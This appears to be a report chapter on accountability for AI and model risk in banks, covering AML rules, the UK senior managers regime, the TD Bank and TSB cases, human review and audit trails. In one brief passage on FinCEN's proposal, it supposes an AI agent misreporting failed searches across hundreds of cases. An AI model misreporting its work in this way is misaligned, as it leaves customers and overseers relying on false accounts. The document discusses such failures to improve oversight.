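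DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) reports that DNB fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 over its controls between January 2021 and May 2022, after finding serious deficiencies in its ongoing monitoring. The fine is consistent with the ruling, and it shows how much a data-driven bank depends on its monitoring. A bank that asks customers fewer questions at the start has less to fall back on if it fails to notice or investigate unusual transactions.

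### American proposals on programmes and AI

The United States' anti-money-laundering proposals have no equivalent of Article 76. They would give banks more freedom in how they fight laundering, and some credit for using AI well. FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes on 7 April 2026 and summarises them in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Banks would have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Each bank would also have to name a compliance officer based in the United States, though staff abroad could do some of the work.

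Under the proposal, FinCEN would generally penalise a bank with a properly designed programme only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) gives examples such as controls that lapse for lack of resources and monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions. An analyst wrongly closing one alert would probably not count as such a failure, but an AI agent misreporting failed searches in hundreds of cases might.

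When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* describes this as a mitigating factor. Buying the software would not be enough, since the proposed wording, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, refers to "demonstrable outputs". The number of reports filed would be a poor measure, because a bank could raise it by reporting everyone. Investigating random samples of unflagged customers would show the bank how much it misses.

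FinCEN also said it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk management to these programmes, and asked for comments on the burden. Ten days later, the banking agencies issued SR 26-2, their non-binding guidance on model risk. Lighter validation would let banks improve their models faster, but it would also make a fault like Starling's incomplete sanctions list easier to miss. A bank that validates less should therefore at least keep its completeness checks.

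None of this is law yet. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), three other agencies published matching proposals in April and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July. It still described them all as proposals in late October. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after it is finalised, so banks have until at least December 2027. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed separate changes to customer due diligence, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed as a way to give banks more flexibility. A bank operating on both sides of the Atlantic may therefore have to add human reviewers to its European customer checks while American regulators give it more room to automate.

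## What the accountable executive must decide and show

The accountable executive must decide how many mistakes the bank will tolerate and how many analysts it will employ, though the largest of these choices belong to the board. The rules on refusals, suspicion reports and account closures determine when a person must take part in a decision, but they rarely set either number. A model can't set them because they depend on how much the bank will spend to protect people from harm. Analysts can't either, since they see one file at a time and don't control the budget.

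*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon) turns the Financial Stability Board's June draft into practical steps for each firm. Under these steps, the board of directors approves the AI strategy and sets how much AI risk the firm will take. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other capital markets firms, adds that boards should focus on risk appetite, accountability and challenge rather than approving individual models. This is sensible, because directors who had to approve 200 models would review none of them closely. Directors still need to know how the models' errors affect customers.

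### Five decisions for executives

The accountable executive has to decide how much error the firm will accept. Suppose a lender's model refuses 800 applicants a month, and the head of lending accepts that up to 3% of those refusals may be wrong. That means up to 24 people a month lose a loan they should have had. The executive should see the limit as both a percentage and a number of people, because 3% alone looks like a technical setting. Wrong approvals need a separate limit, or the lender could meet the first one by lending to more people who will default.

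Executives also decide which uses to forbid. The law rules out some, but a bank may want to go further. Card records can reveal that a customer pays a cancer clinic, and a model might find that such payments predict default. A bank can decide never to use them, even where the law allows it. Executives can also refuse a model because it isn't good enough. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading and found that it did not consistently beat the older, simpler one. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

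The executive decides how many reviewers to pay for, and that decision directly affects quality. The two analysts at the lender in an earlier example can clear the 80 applications that fall in the review band each day, at eight minutes each. But suppose they also have to handle four appeals a day against automatic refusals, at an hour each. The team also does ten blind second reviews a day, at 20 minutes each. The total is 18 hours of work, and two analysts have 16. The head of lending could hire a third analyst, narrow the review band or cut the second reviews from ten to four. If the executive doesn't choose, the analysts will probably make up the time by spending six and a half minutes on each application instead of eight.

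Deciding when to stop a system is easier before anything has gone wrong. Suppose stopping the model costs *S* a day in lost business and overtime, and leaving it running costs *H* a day if a suspected fault is real. If the chance that the fault is real is *q*, stopping is cheaper when

*q* > *S* / *H*.

With *S* at £12,000 and *H* at £60,000, the lender should stop the model once the chance of a real fault reaches 20%. An executive who waits until a fault is more likely than not will wait too long. *H* has to include customers' losses as well as the lender's, or the threshold will be too high.

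Finally, someone has to arrange and pay for compensation. If the money comes from a central fund, the lending business keeps the profit from a loose control while other departments share the cost, so it is better to charge the business that uses the model. When a supplier's model is at fault, the bank should compensate customers first and then try to recover the money. It may not succeed, because financial firms can lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms they want from AI suppliers, according to GFMA.

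### How Britain makes a named manager responsible

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime ties each important activity in a financial firm to a named person. It began with banks in 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms, but the 2019 extension left out firms authorised only for payments or electronic money. A regulator approves each senior manager before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities.

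No function covers AI specifically. For a bank that scores loans, payments and customers, the responsibilities could fall like this:

| Senior management function | What the holder might answer for |
|---|---|
| Chief executive (SMF1) | The total budget, and disputes between the other managers |
| Chief risk officer (SMF4) | Limits on error, and the staff who challenge the business |
| Head of internal audit (SMF5) | Independent checks that the controls work |
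| Money laundering reporting officer (SMF17) | Monitoring for money laundering and reports of suspicion |
| Other overall responsibility (SMF18) | A business line such as lending, including its thresholds and compensation |
| Chief operations officer (SMF24) | Technology, suppliers and the ability to switch a system off |

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told a parliamentary inquiry that firms don't need a new senior management function for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus to remain on the chief operations officer at many firms as a result. That would be a poor result for risk scoring, because a chief operations officer can keep the lending model running reliably but does not decide whether to refuse applicants scored above 15%. The statements of responsibilities should therefore make one manager responsible for the software and another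 for the lending policy it applies, and make clear who acts when a problem involves both.

To hold a senior manager liable under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. This last condition, the "reasonable steps" test, concerns what the manager did with the information available at the time, so a bad outcome alone doesn't prove a failure.

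The regulators' conduct rules apply a similar test to delegation. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. The executive therefore has to delegate to whoever runs the model, such as the head of credit decisions, and can't satisfy the rule by pointing to the model itself.

At firms covered by SS1/23, the senior manager responsible for the model risk framework must assign roles, secure enough staff and systems, and act promptly when validation finds a problem. Business and risk staff remain responsible for the individual models they develop and use. The head of lending therefore can't blame the model risk executive for a threshold that the lending business chose.

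### What the British regulators said about AI in 2026

Lawyers were asking for more detail at the start of the year, and Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance about AI it expects senior managers to have. TheCityUK, which represents British financial firms, said some of its members wanted worked examples of how the rules apply, while others wanted clarification only for problems that firms had clearly defined and evidenced.

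Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* notes that the FCA confirmed in June that it would supervise AI through existing frameworks rather than new rules, including the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices from its supervision, industry contact and AI testing programmes. According to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the collection focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples.

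David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers are more worried about enforcement and warn that the FCA may act on failings it has found at more than 200 firms. Both could be right, because examples can't show a manager exactly how much checking is enough, but they make it harder to argue that a published poor practice was a reasonable step.

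The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. If an agent supplied by a technology company wrongly closes a thousand alerts, the bank's managers will have to explain why they allowed it to happen.

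### Singapore and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines specifically for AI in November 2025 and has now issued them, as Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for 'responsible use' of AI* (2026) reported on 7 October. Firms can take different approaches in proportion to their risks. Under the 2025 draft, the board and senior management were responsible for overseeing AI risk, and firms should keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The draft also included a 12-month transition, which would end in October 2027 if the final version kept it.

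Rating reliance separately is useful because two banks might use the same credit model differently, one to decide applications and the other to provide a second opinion. The model would affect applicants more at the first bank, and that bank would have more difficulty if the model failed.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime resembles the British one and isn't specific to AI. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Accountable persons must take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain financial laws and serious harm to the firm's financial soundness. Firms must also assign particular responsibilities, including compensating customers, to named executives. If an Australian bank's model wrongly refused hardship arrangements to 500 borrowers, the bank would already have an executive responsible for compensating them.

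| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Senior Managers regime | AI risk guidelines, alongside 2021 guidelines on individual accountability | Financial Accountability Regime |
| Legal force | Law and binding rules | Guidance, which the regulator considers when it assesses a firm's risk | Law |
| Specific to AI | No, but the FCA has published examples | Yes | No |
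| Main consequences for an executive | A fine, public censure or a ban | None directly under the guidelines | Loss of deferred bonus, or disqualification |

Accountable executives face more personal risk under the British and Australian regimes, but Singapore's guidelines explain more clearly what they should do about AI. A bank in London or Sydney could use those guidelines as a checklist, although following them wouldn't prove that a manager had taken reasonable steps.

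### TD Bank let the budget decide what it monitored

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. The bank and its American parent company agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Department of Justice, TD did not automatically monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of its total volume. These included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles many American wages and bills.

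TD's management knew its monitoring was weak, because regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about it. Senior executives still enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which required that its budget not rise from year to year, even as its profits and risks grew. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements and added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. TD admitted that in 2019 its head of anti-money-laundering work told the executive responsible for that budget that the bank had historically underspent on compliance. Even so, it spent less on the American programme in 2021 than in 2018.

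Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

The Justice Department's announcement does not say whether TD's directors ever saw a figure for coverage, the share of transactions that the bank monitored. The bank could easily have produced this figure, and directors would have found it hard to ignore. Without it, they could have received an accurate report that analysts had cleared every alert on time and not known that the alerts covered only 8% of the money. U.S. Bank limited its alerts, but its staff found evidence of what the limits missed by sampling just below the alert thresholds. The same kind of sample would have missed TD's unmonitored payments because they had no scores.

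Every bank limits its compliance spending, and the executive who sets the limit should have to sign a list of what the bank will not monitor as a result. A finance director may find it easy to approve "no increase in the monitoring budget" but would find it much harder to sign "we will not monitor domestic transfers", which a regulator could read later.

The OCC settlement put some of this responsibility on the board. Before TD's American banks pay a dividend, their directors must certify that the banks have given enough money and staff to remediation.

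### TSB's information chief relied on a supplier's promises

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed. The problems affected all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and normal service did not fully return until December. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 the FCA and PRA fined it £48.65 million.

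In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had broken the conduct rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. TSB had outsourced the platform to SABIS, a technology company in the same banking group, and SABIS depended on dozens of other suppliers.

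Abarca knew how much the migration depended on SABIS. Shortly before the migration, SABIS assured TSB that it was ready, but some of the supporting statements from its own suppliers expressed only good intentions or expectations. The PRA found that he did not make sure TSB obtained enough assurance about SABIS's readiness. He also did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job during the project, even after TSB had to replan it.

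The board, which decided to go ahead, had also missed a warning. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board commissioned, found that some parts of the project were as much as seven months behind when the bank delayed it by about four months. The directors did not ask how the project would make up the difference.

Neither SABIS's platform nor TD's monitoring system was AI in the current sense, but banks also buy AI from outside suppliers. An executive who receives a letter stating "our model has been validated for consumer lending" is in much the same position as Abarca. The letter leaves out who tested the model, on whose customers and with what results. If the supplier won't provide these details, the bank should test the model itself or not buy it.

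Abarca's case shows that a senior manager can be personally liable for not asking enough questions, even when a specialist company does the work. His fine was much smaller than TSB's, and only TSB compensated customers.

### Does someone need to review every output?

In May 2026, Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human review of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. The officials want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI for the same work.

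The Asian Banker interprets the Financial Stability Board's June draft as favouring high-level human control of AI agents, because nobody can approve every decision as the number of agents grows. GFMA argues that automated checks and independent testing may work better for lower-risk uses than a manual step that adds nothing.

The other reason is that a reviewer can correct an output but not its cause. Suppose a language model drafts 5,000 credit memos a month, each with 20 facts from a borrower's accounts, and gets 1% of the facts wrong. If errors are independent, about 910 memos contain at least one. The process owner could halve the error rate by having ordinary software copy the figures.

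| Arrangement | Faulty memos left each month |
|---|---|
| No review, original process | 910 |
| Reviewers who catch 65% of faulty memos | 320 |
| Better process, no review | 480 |
| Better process and the same reviewers | 170 |

On these figures, the better process removes almost half of the faulty memos without anyone reading them, but replacing the reviewers with it would leave more faulty memos than before. The regulators' argument therefore supports putting someone in charge of the process more strongly than it supports ending review of the memos. The law may also require a person to take part in individual decisions, as the EU will for account closures.

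Whoever is put in charge risks becoming a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame and the system's reputation survives. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually in conditions that automation had poorly prepared them for. An analyst who has eight minutes to check an AI-written memo could be in a similar position.

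Making an executive responsible for the whole process takes some of that blame off the analyst, but it could just shift it to an executive who has little control over the results. City AM's *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* points out that a named British manager stays legally accountable however the firm produces its results, but that it is unclear how to meet that responsibility when AI works faster than any human oversight function. The Financial Stability Board's draft states that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring.

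The comparison with a pilot is weaker for an executive who can refuse to launch a system, hire more reviewers or switch it off. Those powers justify more responsibility, and an executive who used them properly has some protection under the reasonable steps test. Some executives don't have those powers. TD's head of anti-money-laundering work complained about underspending to the person who controlled the money. If a bank names one executive as responsible for monitoring but lets someone else set the budget, it should hold both responsible. When TD pleaded guilty, prosecutors had charged two bank insiders over the laundering schemes but no senior executive, as Elish's argument would lead us to expect.

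When a firm assigns responsibilities, it can check whether each person has the authority to meet them. Next to each name, it should write what that person can change, how much they can spend and what they can stop. If all three entries are blank, that person would be blamed for failures they had no authority to prevent.

### A monthly report on one page

An executive needs information to take reasonable steps, but the one figure that matters may be hard to find in a 60-page pack of model statistics. The report below is for the head of lending at the lender with two analysts. In a month of 20 working days, the model scored 8,000 applications, approved 5,600, sent 1,600 to analysts and refused 800.

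| Measure | This month | Limit | Action if the limit is breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that never reached the model | 40 of 8,040 | 8 | Operations staff find the cause and process the applications within two days |
| Defaults among 5,600 loans the model approved a year ago | 121 (112 predicted) | 143 | Validators investigate |
| Wrong automatic refusals, from blind audits | 5 of 100 | 3% | Audit 200 more, and suspend automatic refusals if the rate is clearly above 3% |
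| Planted errors that analysts caught in the past 12 months | 125 of 192 (65%) | At least 60% | Reduce caseloads and retest |
| Analyst time available per file | 6.5 minutes | At least 8 minutes | Hire an analyst or narrow the review band |
| Successful appeals | 12 of 80 (15%) | 20% | Chief risk officer reviews the refusal threshold |
| Time since the last rehearsal without the model | 7 months | 6 months | Rehearse within two weeks |
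| Oldest unpaid compensation case | 41 days | 30 days | Head of lending explains the delay to the chief executive |

Five of the eight measures have breached their limits, but they aren't equally urgent. The 40 missing applications come first, because the applicants are waiting for an answer and the same fault may be losing more applications every day.

The audit found five wrong refusals in 100. At that rate, about 40 people a month would be wrongly refused, more than the 24 that the executive accepted. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the true rate could still be within the 3% limit. If 200 more audits leave the rate at 5%, the interval will narrow to between 3.1% and 8.1%. All of that range is above the limit, so the lender should then suspend automatic refusals.

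Suspending automatic refusals would send another 40 files a day to analysts who are already short of time. Their work would rise from 18 hours a day to a little over 23, which three analysts could just manage. A third analyst would therefore fix the shortage of time and allow the lender to suspend automatic refusals if it has to. The executive could miss this by dealing with each row separately.

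The default figure is within its limit of three standard deviations above the prediction. As in the earlier example, a bad year could cause a breach even if the model is sound, so a breach should start an investigation rather than automatically stop the model.

The risk function should produce the report, because the head of lending has an interest in how it looks. For each breach, the executive records a decision, a reason and a date, and "noted" does not count as a decision. If the head of lending chooses to leave the team at two analysts for another month, the record should include that choice, and the chief risk officer should be able to object in writing. The record will later help show whether the executive took reasonable steps.

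The board needs only a few of these figures each quarter, including any limit the lender has breached for three months running. It should also see the coverage figure and the list of what the lender has chosen not to monitor.

### How an auditor traces one case

Totals can be wrong even when every manager believes them, so internal audit should follow individual cases from start to finish. The self-employed plasterer in an earlier example asked for £8,000, received a risk score of 17%, appealed and got £5,000. An auditor who picks her case would need these records:

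| Record | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Application and outside data, as they were that day | Whether the data match their original sources |
| Model version, score and main reasons | Whether the same version still gives 17% for the same data |
| Refusal threshold in force, and who approved it | Whether the setting in the software matches the approved 15% |
| Refusal letter | Whether it gave the right reasons and explained how to appeal |
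| Analyst's notes, documents and log of files opened | Whether the bank statements support the note, and whether the analyst read them |
| Limits on the analyst's authority | Whether the analyst could approve £5,000 at that score |
| Loan agreement and payments since | Whether the bank paid out what the analyst approved, and whether she is repaying |
| Monthly report | Whether the month's figures count her as a successful appeal |

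The threshold check can reveal a failure that no analyst would notice. If a committee approved a change from 14% to 15% in March but nobody updated the software until May, the lender refused some people for two months under a rule it had abolished. The last check is whether the month's figures include her appeal. If they don't, other appeals may be missing too, and the head of lending has been making decisions from a faulty report.

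Auditors should start some traces from the score and others from outcomes such as loans paid out, letters sent and complaints received. Tracing back from outcomes might reveal applications that failed to reach the model and so don't appear in its log. If one case in 20 has a broken trail, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

Devin, who responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation as an individual, argues that existing regimes don't specify what evidence a firm needs to reconstruct and defend a decision made with AI's help. But GFMA, responding to the same consultation, warns against detailed documentation requirements. Most of the records in the table cost little because the software creates them anyway. Keeping old versions of a model in working order is expensive, so a lender could do that only for models that decide loans. For less important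 models, it could store just the scores and reasons.

The lender also has to keep its records long enough to explain past decisions. The EU requires lenders to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but many borrowers take longer than that to default. In Britain, customers can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, and sometimes later. If the lender deletes the plasterer's file after six months and she complains in the third year, the executive won't be able to show how the lender reached its decision.
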